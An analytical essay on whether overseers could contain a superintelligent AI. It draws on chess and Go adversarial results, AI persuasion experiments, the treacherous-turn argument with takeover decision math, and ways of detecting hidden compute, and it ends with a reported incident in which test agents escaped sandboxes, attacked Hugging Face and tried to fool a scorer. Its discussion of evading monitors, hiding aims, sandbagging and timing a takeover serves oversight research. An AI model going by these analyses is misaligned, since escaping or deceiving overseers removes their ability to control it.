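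Other results come from the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the handicap programs on his home computers. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2024) gives the scores of Joel Benjamin, a three-time US champion who played hundreds of practice games at various handicaps. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost a match with an extra rook. He did worse with an extra knight, according to *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025). *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports that Jeffery Xiong won a $300 prize for the first strong player to beat Leela over a series of games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. Leela played more than 400 games against masters and grandmasters at the time limit used for the prize, and Xiong was the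 only player to come out ahead.

| Leela's handicap | Human's time | Human player and rating | Human's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 min + 3 s a move | Benjamin, about 2480 | 94% |
| Queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | Xiong, over 2700 at blitz | 59% |
| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 17 players, average 2166 | 29% |
| Rook | 10 min + 3 s | Benjamin | 28% |
| Rook | mostly 3 min + 2 s | Top-50 grandmasters, average 2714 | 25% |
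| Rook | 3 min + 2 s | Nakamura, about 2800 | 32% |
| Knight | 10 min + 3 s | Benjamin | 10% |
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s | Nakamura | 13% |

Benjamin's scores are the most useful for judging the size of the handicap because the player and the time limit stay the same. By the Elo formula, an extra rook was worth about 210 rating points more to him than an extra knight, and an extra queen was worth about 640 points more than an extra rook. Leela's lead in skill was therefore worth more than a rook, but much less than a queen, against a grandmaster playing fairly fast.

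Time to think matters about as much as material. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) compares the engine's blitz and 90-minute results when it starts without a rook, and estimates that the longer games improve human play by about 600 rating points. By its estimate, a 90-minute game against the engine would be even for a player rated about 2400 with an extra rook, or about 2600 with an extra knight. It also reports that Awonder Liang, another grandmaster, lost six and drew four of his three-minute games with an extra knight, but won one and drew three in the rest of the match. Overseers gain the advantage of extra time if they can make an AI system wait for their decisions.

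Some of the online figures probably overstate Leela's strength. The essay *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning stop playing or move to a harder setting, while people who lose keep trying. Players also tend to copy Leela's fast pace. These problems hardly affect the Jerusalem games, where many of the players were teenagers and probably stronger than their ratings. Even there, players with an extra rook won only when they made almost no mistakes, scoring at least 97% accuracy as measured by another chess program.

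Even a beginner can beat a strong chess engine if the engine's handicap is large enough. A commenter on the same essay, who had played perhaps fifteen normal games, beat Leela within about ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. Once a few more pieces were off the board, Leela had so few possible moves that the beginner could check each one for danger. Overseers may therefore gain more by limiting what a system can do than by trying to think of everything it might do.

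Leela also had far more practice than a system trying to escape could expect. By December 2025 its handicap versions had played over a million games online, and the people running them regularly dropped openings that had gone badly. An AI may get only one attempt against its overseers. On the other hand, overseers don't know exactly how large their advantage is, while a chess player can count the pieces.

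*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* also warns against using these games to judge whether people can safely get research out of an AI they don't trust. Its author doubts they can, but for reasons that don't depend on how well a superintelligence would fight. People would struggle to tell good research from research that only looks good, and if the AI failed at the job, its developers would make it smarter and give it more tools.

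### Simple attacks on superhuman Go programs

In chess, a human with an advantage over a program has to play almost perfectly to keep it. In Go, researchers found a way to win from an equal position against programs that are far better than any person.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position, and it learned only from games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it doesn't play Go well. It usually lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo misjudges the danger until it can no longer save the ring. Human experts can learn this strategy and use it without a computer's help, and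 it also works against other superhuman Go programs.

People can easily teach a novice to defend against this, so it looked like a fault KataGo's developers could fix. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs.

The first repair was to include positions with such rings in KataGo's training. The repaired program never lost to the original attacker, but after further training, which took 8% as much computing power as the repair, the attacker won 92% of games. A different attacker won 91% with a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo's developer added examples of the newer attacks to its training too, and the researchers then trained another attacker that beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games. That version examined 65,536 positions per move, about a thousand times what it needs to be superhuman.

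The second repair was a nine-round arms race in which the researchers trained the defender against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new defender. The final defender rarely lost to the attackers it had trained against. But when it searched 512 positions per move, a new attacker that had never played the earlier defenders won 81% of games against it with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. The defender did better with more search.

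For the third repair, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type behind most language models. The new program reached professional strength but had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play. A program that only plays an opponent with its own habits may never come across a position that both misjudge.

As of the May 2024 network, nobody had fixed this weakness, although the extra training made KataGo harder to beat when it searched many positions per move. A program can play at a superhuman level on average and still make errors that an amateur would avoid, and more training of the same kind doesn't reliably remove them. This counts against the strong claim, because overseers might find such an error in a much more capable system, especially if they can test frozen copies of it in as many staged situations as they like.

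The Go results don't show that a superintelligence would have a weakness of this kind. KataGo does not learn during a match, so it loses to the same trick a hundred times in a row, while a system that surpasses people at virtually all tasks should notice the trick after losing once. Also, a computer found the ring attack, not clever human players, and it did so by playing an enormous number of games against a target that couldn't change.

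The same method could work against the overseers. If they use a neural network to watch the system, that monitor may have blind spots too, and a system that can test the monitor without limit could search for them. Overseers can make the search harder by not letting the system see what the monitor flags.

### From words to power

An AI that has no money and controls no machines can still talk to people, unless its overseers prevent this and give up most of its usefulness. If it can persuade someone to give it access, it can gain power.

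The best evidence on how persuasive AI is compared with skilled people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and members of the public by 8.2.

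The researchers then let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This didn't significantly improve their results. But when the researchers held the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Normally it replied in under a second with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. Its advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, whether or not they are accurate. Overseers could remove that advantage by limiting how much and how fast a system writes.

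The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is somewhat reassuring about elections but less so about overseers, because a person who is persuaded to give away a password can't undo that by regretting it a month later.

#### Do bigger models persuade better?

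If persuasion improved quickly with model size, present results would be a poor guide to how persuasive a superintelligence could be. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured the trend with 76,977 people and 19 language models, trained with amounts of computing power that varied more than ten-thousandfold. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of about 1.6 points. The average effect was 9.4 points, so if the trend continued, doubling it through size alone would take roughly a million times as much computing power.

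These results showed no sign of a ceiling, but the gains were small for the computing power used. Among models that companies had tuned themselves, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. Tuning mattered more than size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, presumably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Giving the models personal information about the user added less than half a point on average.

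Later models have become more persuasive by at least one standard. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. Talking to one of the four earlier models raised support for an immigration policy by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. A similar experiment with an older model had found no significant difference between AI and campaign advertisements. So the evidence up to late 2025 doesn't show that persuasion is levelling off, or that it is growing as fast as skill in mathematics or programming. There may also be a limit to how far anyone, however clever, can persuade people.

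#### Opinions, actions and secrecy

To gain power, an AI has to get people to do things, and changing their opinions may not be enough. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, and the AI mainly increased signing among people who already sympathised. An AI looking for help might therefore do better to find an employee who already agrees with it than to convert a sceptical one.

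People give up almost nothing by signing a petition. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests, and they object that most persuasion tests ask people to give up little or nothing. In a 2026 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who had just earned a £1 bonus could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because people can enjoy giving a pound to charity, whereas an employee who helped an AI escape could lose their job or their freedom.

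Keeping its aims secret can also make an AI less persuasive. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot for everyday purposes. For some of them, the researchers told the chatbot to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by one openly persuasive conversation. Four in ten people in the secret-persuasion group never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers added features to encourage it. People in that group were also more likely to rate the chatbot as biased and as trying to persuade them.

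The chatbot had instructions to be restrained, and a more capable system might find better openings. Still, Velez and colleagues show that secrecy limits persuasion, because the most persuasive conversations are also the easiest to recognise.

All of these experiments measure average effects on strangers, mostly after a conversation of less than fifteen minutes. An AI trying to get out needs to persuade only one person with the right access, and it might talk to the same few employees every day for months. Overseers can reduce that risk by requiring several people to approve anything dangerous. If an AI could persuade one employee in a hundred, requiring two randomly chosen employees to agree independently would cut its chances to one in ten thousand. This helps much less if the AI can choose whom to ask, or if the employees influence each other.

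### Many copies of an ordinary mind

All these contests set one clever system against people, but an AI could also run as many copies at once. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that AI could overpower humanity without being any cleverer than people. Training an advanced model takes far more computing power than running it, so Karnofsky estimates that a company that had trained a human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year.

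Suppose training the AI takes 10^30 operations, and one copy needs 10^14 operations per second to think at human speed. Over a year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, a copy would use about 3 × 10^21 operations, so the computing power used for training could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. That is about one copy for every sixteen people of working age in the world. The copies could earn money, hack into computers, recruit human helpers and set up where people could not easily switch them off. Both starting figures are very uncertain, but even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, there would still be three million copies.

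This weakens a common reply to the argument about out-planning, namely that no machine will be a superhuman genius. But it may still depend on a kind of superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence is outdoing about 200,000 person-years of expert work, and 300 million well-coordinated copies with expert skills would do 1,500 times that much work in a year. Even if no single copy were a superhuman genius, together they might count as what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence.

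The copies would also have to share a goal and co-ordinate without their overseers noticing, while running on computers that people own. Karnofsky calculates how many copies a company could run, but somebody would still have to decide to run them. Companies have strong commercial reasons to do that, so his argument doesn't depend on the AI stealing the hardware at the start.

Having many copies of an AI does not protect against mistakes that all the copies share. The trick that beats one copy of the Go program KataGo beats every copy, and overseers who found a similar weakness in one copy of an AI could use it against all the others. The soldiers in a human army of the same size would not all share a single flaw.

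### The conquistadors as a precedent

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, discusses three historical cases in which a small group beat a much larger one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque seized several of the main Indian Ocean ports for Portugal within a few years. Kokotajlo concludes that a modest lead in technology and experience, together with skilful diplomacy, can be enough to take over a region, so an AI might not need an overwhelming lead either.

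Historians have substantially qualified the story of the two Spanish conquests. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall disputes the idea that a handful of adventurers won alone. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local enemies of the Aztecs fought beside Cortés, for reasons of their own. Smallpox killed a large part of the population during the war, including an Aztec emperor. Pizarro arrived just as a civil war between two Inca brothers was ending. The conquests also took longer than legend suggests, and an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

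Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso. But Afonso took ports and sea routes, not large inland empires, and he failed at Calicut and Aden. Other small expeditions ended in disaster. Of about 300 men who marched into Florida with Pánfilo de Narváez in 1528, four survived. Anyone who looks only at the famous victories will overestimate how often a small force wins.

The precedent is more relevant because local allies were important to the Spanish, and an AI would also need people to act for it at first. It could look for them among rival companies and governments, each hoping to use it against the others. The Tlaxcalans' decision to ally with the Spanish was reasonable given what they knew, but it helped bring their whole region under Spanish rule.

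The comparison with Cortés is weakest on who controls the technology. Cortés brought his own swords, horses and ships, and the Aztecs had no way to disable them from a distance. An AI would start on computers that its opponents built, power and can inspect, so it would first have to gain the control over its equipment that the Spaniards had when they landed.

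## What hiding would require

An AI whose overseers control its hardware can't defy them openly until it has taken that control away. In the meantime, it has to keep them from learning anything that would make them stop it. It might hide particular actions, its aims, its abilities or its existence.

Individual actions are the easiest to hide, because an AI that does thousands of tasks a day produces more work than anyone can read. Hiding aims takes longer but may need very little lying, since an AI can do what its overseers ask while wanting something else. To hide an ability, an AI has to deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. It has to do this consistently on every test that involves the ability, while its developers keep looking for ways to get better results out of it.

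A superintelligent AI's existence would be the hardest thing to hide, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a large budget, and the company that trains it knows the model exists. Unless the developers keep it secret, a superintelligence could go unnoticed in only two ways. Copies of a known system could run without the knowledge or permission of those responsible for it, which is called covert deployment. Or everyone could know about the system without anyone recognising it as superintelligent, in which case it would be hiding its abilities rather than its existence.

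### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's best-known argument about concealment concerns aims. He used the name "treacherous turn" for an AI that behaves well while it is weak and acts on other aims once it is strong. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The AI has aims that its overseers would oppose.
2. It understands that they would retrain it or shut it down if they knew, and that it would then fail to achieve those aims.
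3. While it is too weak to prevent this, it does best by co-operating, because good behaviour keeps it running and earns it trust and access.
4. At some level of ability, it can resist being shut down and take what it wants by force, so it no longer gains anything by co-operating.
5. It therefore behaves well until it reaches that level and badly afterwards, and overseers who judged it by its behaviour get no warning.

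*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives an example of how such aims could arise, in which training has taught an AI to maximise its reward. The AI could get the most reward by tampering with the computer that issues it, but people would stop the AI if they found out. It would also need electricity and spare parts to keep the rewards coming. It would therefore have a reason to hide its intentions until it had a workable plan for taking over.

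*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that to keep up a long deception, an AI would need to be able to deceive people, understand its own situation and plan strategically. Some of the good behaviour in step 3 may be sincere, though. *Treacherous Turn*, an article on the forum LessWrong, points out that a weak agent has ordinary reasons to trade and co-operate with others. Its behaviour changes later because it has better options, even if it was never pretending.

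*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) turns the choice in step 4 into a calculation. An AI collects rewards step by step, and at each step people shut it down with probability p. It values a reward one step away at γ times the same reward now, so a far-sighted AI has a γ close to 1. It can also take over at a one-off cost C, after which nobody can shut it down. If the reward is 1 per step, the values of the two options are:

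Taking over: 1/(1 − γ) − C

Never taking over: 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

Suppose p is 1%. For a far-sighted AI with a discount factor γ of 0.99, an unthreatened future is worth 100 and a supervised one about 50, so the AI gains from a takeover as long as it gives up less than about 50 to achieve it. For a short-sighted AI with γ = 0.5, the values are 2 and 1.98, so it would give up almost nothing to take over.

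The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds, and an AI that was sure of winning would have no reason to hide. If a failed attempt instead leaves the AI with nothing, the far-sighted AI needs a slightly better than even chance of success, even if trying has no other drawback. With worse odds, it does better to co-operate, and to wait if its odds are improving. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly argues that people have less reason to plan an escape from a secure prison. He adds that escaping could be easy while taking over remains very hard, which matters for an AI that gains little from escape alone.

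The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, complains that people present arguments like Bostrom's as showing that terrible outcomes are likely, when the arguments show only that such outcomes are possible. His description fits the five steps, which explain what an AI would do if it had the wrong aims and planned far ahead, but not how often training produces such an AI.

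### The clumsy stage

Goertzel also argued, against the treacherous turn, that a system with limited resources should find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because a web of lies quickly gets complicated. An AI would presumably be able to want to hide things before it was good at hiding them. Its first lies would be as easy to see through as a small child's, so its overseers would catch it. This idea is known as the "sordid stumble", and the fact that people have caught present AI models concealing things gives it some support.

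One reply is that there may be no first lie to catch. A company might train an AI to choose news stories that readers will label "unbiased". The AI might learn that readers give the label more freely when one of the stories is outrageously slanted, because the others look fair beside it. It would then have been misleading people since its training began, because that earned higher ratings, so there would be no later point at which it started to lie.

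Another reply is that an AI may have nothing to hide until it is already very capable. Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, which for years it pursues by working well and being pleasant. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to realise that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better, and by then it may also be intelligent enough to conceal that plan.

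Overseers can also waste the warning they get from catching the AI in a lie if they simply retrain it each time, since retraining may only teach it to lie better.

Goertzel's objection is a good reason to expect warnings from some systems, particularly if several companies build many systems of gradually increasing ability. It is less reassuring about any one system, because an AI that went from clumsy to skilful within a single training run would give its overseers very few chances to notice.

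### How secrecy wears out

If a secret has probability p of coming out on each of n independent occasions, it stays hidden through all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.01 and n = 100, that probability is about 37%.

| Chance of discovery each time | After 10 occasions | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |

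*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers people who break a treaty by training an AI on 131 small clusters of chips, hidden among about 235,000 American business sites that could each conceal one. A random inspection has only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding a cluster, but about 2,650 inspections a year for two years would find at least one with 95% probability. The US workplace-safety agency already carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. A training run a tenth of the size would need only 13 clusters, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year over the same two years to have the same chance of finding one. These figures assume that an inspector who visits the right site always recognises the cluster.

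The formula can be badly wrong if the occasions aren't independent. Suppose overseers use one monitor, which has a 1% chance of being able to detect a certain kind of deception. Each occasion still carries a 1% risk of discovery. But if the monitor misses the first deception, it will miss all the others, so the secret has a 99% chance of surviving 100 occasions. Overseers therefore gain more from adding a different kind of check than from repeating the same one. An AI can also reduce the risk on each occasion by acting only when it expects nobody to notice.

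Dependence can also work against the AI. A strange but inconclusive result may lead overseers to look more closely next time, and catching one copy of an AI may expose the others.

The odds can also reverse if the AI needs to stay hidden only until it succeeds once. The AI's position is decisive if nobody can stop it any longer, so it no longer needs to hide. Suppose that on each occasion the AI is discovered with probability p, reaches a decisive position with probability s, or does neither. Its chance of reaching a decisive position before anyone discovers it is then s/(s + p). If p is 1% and s is 0.1%, that chance is about 9%. If p stays at 1% but s is 4%, the chance is 80%.

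### Chips, electricity, network traffic and money

An AI has to run on physical machines, which use electricity and cost money. Researchers who study how to enforce AI treaties have worked out how visible these machines are. They mostly consider governments and companies, but the chips would use just as much power if an AI controlled them.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave roughly a million unaccounted for, which would limit the size of any hidden cluster. That limit is high, since Parshall estimates that about 20,000 H100s, a common type of AI chip, could complete a very large training run in two years.

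A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts (Scher and Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025). Satellites can usually spot data centres above about 10 megawatts by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every one below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes very hard at these sizes, and that nobody can rule out even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owners are trying to hide it.

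Parshall is more optimistic about finding small sites because AI chips run day and night. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had demand as steady as an AI cluster's. Sixteen H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts, as much as twenty American homes. Electricity companies already find loads of this size. Illegal cannabis farms in British Columbia once stole about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, at some 4,000 sites by Parshall's estimate. The utility cut the theft by more than 80%, partly by comparing the power entering each part of the grid with the readings on customers' meters. This doesn't work for a cluster that shares a meter with a much larger customer, so Parshall's plan also needs inspections.

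Hardware also needs people to maintain it. Parshall expects each small cluster to need a technician's visit about once a year. Electricians and internet providers might also notice an unusual installation. An AI without human helpers couldn't keep such a site running for long.

Network traffic limits how thinly an AI can spread itself. *14.1 Would we know if AGI is already born?*, a popular essay, points out that a large model scattered across the world would have to wait for data at every step. The essay estimates that a sentence that takes a second to produce in one server room would then take hours. Moving the whole model out of a data centre avoids this delay, but the transfer is large and crosses networks that security staff watch.

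Purchases leave records as well. A data centre needs many specialised components besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests using suppliers' documents to find undeclared sites. It adds that a well-hidden site with strong security would be hard to find with these methods.

All these traces grow with the size of the operation. Karnofsky's 300 million copies, at 10^14 operations per second each, would need about 30 million H100s, more than all the chips Epoch AI counted. With cooling, they would draw nearly 50 gigawatts, which nobody could hide. A few copies of an already trained model might need only a handful of chips. If they ran on the developer's own computers, the electricity use would look normal from outside, and the evidence would be inside the company, where chips would be doing work nobody had ordered. So an AI could stay small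 enough to escape notice, but might then be too small to reach a decisive position.

### Waiting for decades or acting early

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that a hostile superintelligence might be in no hurry, because an AI doesn't age and decades might mean little to it. It could spend that time gathering resources and making people depend on it for energy, finance and government, until they could no longer resist.

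The longer an AI hides, the more chances its overseers have to find out. With a 1% risk of discovery each month, a secret has less than a 3% chance of lasting thirty years. The monthly risk might fall over time as people came to trust the AI and checked it less, which is part of Yampolskiy's scenario.

A bigger problem for a patient AI is that its developers may replace it. Suppose it has a 10% chance of success if it acts now and would have a 90% chance in ten years. If there is a 10% chance each year that its developers replace it, it has a 35% chance of lasting ten years, so waiting gives it about a 31% chance of success. If the yearly chance of replacement is 30%, waiting gives it less than a 3% chance of success, and it does better to act at once. The break-even point is about 20% a year. AI companies tend to replace their leading models within a year or so, which puts the yearly chance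 well above that.

An AI might still wait if it expected its successors to want the same things. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* gives reasons to doubt that they would. A self-interested AI gains nothing from a successor that is self-interested too. If the aims that result from training are more or less random, two generations are unlikely to share them, and developers can make a match even less likely by changing the training data. The AI could try to shape its successor's aims, but it would have to do so secretly, and its developers would already have failed to shape its own aims while working openly.

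Imminent replacement also makes an AI harder to deter. Parshall borrows a rule from the theory of inspections, on which a rational actor breaks the rules if

P(caught) < gain / (gain + penalty)

An AI that expects to be obsolete in a few months loses little if its overseers shut it down today. If the gain from hiding successfully is 99 times as large as that loss, it will try unless its chance of being caught is above 99%.

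Redwood Research suggests giving such an AI something to lose. Developers could promise to fund a foundation that serves the AI's interests, as long as this harms nobody, in return for evidence of its real aims and help making later systems safe. The main difficulty is convincing the AI that people would keep the promise. The AI may also want something that people can't or won't give.

If early systems act before they are ready, overseers will see failed attempts before they face a more capable AI. But overseers can't count on that. In Redwood Research's scenario, the early AI finds several security holes but no plan worth the risk, so it mostly does its job. The company then replaces it without learning its goals, and its more dangerous successor takes over.

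### When people keep the secret

Developers might know they had built a superintelligence and hide it from everyone else. The essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes a hypothetical company that uses AI to do its AI research and goes from roughly human-level systems to superintelligence within months. The company might keep quiet to avoid spurring on competitors or attracting foreign spies. It might also fear that its own government would shut it down or take it over.

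A secret this large would usually involve too many people to last. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, a secret shared by 1,000 people has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting the year. With 20 people, the chance is 82%. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* predicts that AI will make the smaller group possible, because a few senior researchers could direct thousands of AI workers. A company can erase these AI workers' memories and read everything they write, and it could use other AI systems to watch its remaining human staff.

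Physical traces would reveal little in this case. The data centres would already be there, and from outside, a building full of chips answering customers' questions looks the same as one full of chips doing secret research. Money is a harder problem, because the essay puts the cost at very roughly $10 billion to $100 billion, and investors like to see products. The company could keep selling its weaker models, or find a few rich customers in an industry such as finance.

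Even if an employee announced that superintelligence had arrived, people might dismiss the news because they have heard many exaggerated claims about AI. A reader commented that the employee would need proof, such as records of the system at work or internal papers. The author became somewhat more hopeful about whistleblowers after the discussion. Scher and Thiergart list other ways people give secrets away, including spies, accidental leaks and interviews with inspectors.

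The author considers a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible", which seems about right for a secret that has to last only a few months. Foreign intelligence agencies would have strong reasons to look for it, and they would need only one source. Such secrecy would also make it easier for the AI to hide its aims from its developers, because fewer people would know about the system and might notice something wrong with it.

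### "One may already exist"

If a superintelligence could hide, people sometimes add, there may be one already, and we wouldn't know. Bayes' rule shows how much the lack of any sign should count against this. Let h be the probability that a hidden superintelligence exists, before considering whether anyone has seen signs of it, and let d be the probability that people would have noticed it by now if it did. After seeing nothing, the probability becomes

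h(1 − d) / (h(1 − d) + 1 − h)

Suppose the prior probability of a hidden superintelligence, h, is 1 in 1,000. Then 1,000 out of a million worlds like ours would contain one. If the probability that people would notice it, d, is 90%, they would notice it in 900 of those worlds. That leaves 100 worlds with an unnoticed superintelligence among about 999,000 where nobody has seen anything, so seeing nothing lowers the probability to about 1 in 10,000. If a hidden system would leave no sign, d is 0 and the probability stays at 1 in 1,000, because seeing nothing is then no evidence for or against a hidden superintelligence.

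The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, and there are reasons to start lower. The known models are not yet even AGI by Genewein and colleagues' standard, so a superintelligence that already existed would have to come from a secret training run or be a known model hiding most of what it can do. A secret run would need chips and electricity on a large scale. Training strengthens abilities that improve a model's results, and developers measure those results as they go, so it is hard to see how a known model could have acquired enormous abilities without ever showing them.

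Some critics of the treacherous turn complain that it makes doubt permanent, since a good enough deceiver would pass any test, and they are partly right. If there is a 5% chance that an AI is a deceiver that can pass every test its overseers have, passing those tests can never raise their confidence in it above 95%.

The same limit applies to a hidden superintelligence. Suppose "nine times in ten" means that nine out of ten possible hidden systems would soon leave a sign that people now look for, and the tenth never would. The first year without such a sign lowers the probability to 1 in 10,000, but more years without one don't lower it further. To do that, people would have to look for a kind of sign that the tenth system does leave.

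## What present AI systems have concealed, and how it came to light

Nobody has found a hidden superintelligence, but people have caught much weaker AI systems concealing what they did. In the best-documented case, from July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that can use tools and take many steps without a person's help.

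The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well an AI can break into software. Each had to use one specified flaw in a program to extract a piece of secret data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it put each agent in a sandbox, a computing environment that should have had no connection to the internet or to other agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated anyway. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

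About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

### Three months of signs

OpenAI traces the first signs to April in its technical report on the incident. The agents could install software from Artifactory, an internal package store, and over several weeks they turned it into a message board and a route to the internet.

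| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a first stray file to Artifactory | Nobody at the time, as far as OpenAI reports |
| 12 May | Posted a first message, asking other agents for a missing file | Nobody at the time, as far as OpenAI reports |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
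| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to the test and let the test run |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found the break-in and took Artifactory offline |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | Nobody at the time, as far as OpenAI reports |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cut them off on 13 July |
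| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff stopped the test |

OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, three months after the first stray file and about eight weeks after its staff first saw the message board. The agents had made little effort to hide the board from people. On-call staff knew about it in late June, but when Artifactory failed a week later, the managers responsible for incident response didn't know the board existed or why it mattered. The managers had Artifactory rebuilt without the flaw the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again less than 48 hours after the rebuild.

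Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attackers had reached any of OpenAI's data. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out the irony of this in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The two companies realised they were investigating the same incident only when they compared stolen credentials.

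### Deceiving a scorer that did not exist

Within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents could calculate the correct flag for any task. They didn't submit it, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. So hundreds of them tried to make false solutions look genuine. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, 97 gave this as one of their reasons, according to the AI system that Wijk and colleagues used to classify them.

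OpenAI had set up no such check. Any of the agents could have passed by submitting the flag, but they spent days trying to deceive a scorer they had imagined. They also discussed their plans openly in their chains of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works, and apparently assumed that the scorer wouldn't read it. A system that understood its overseers better would have avoided both mistakes.

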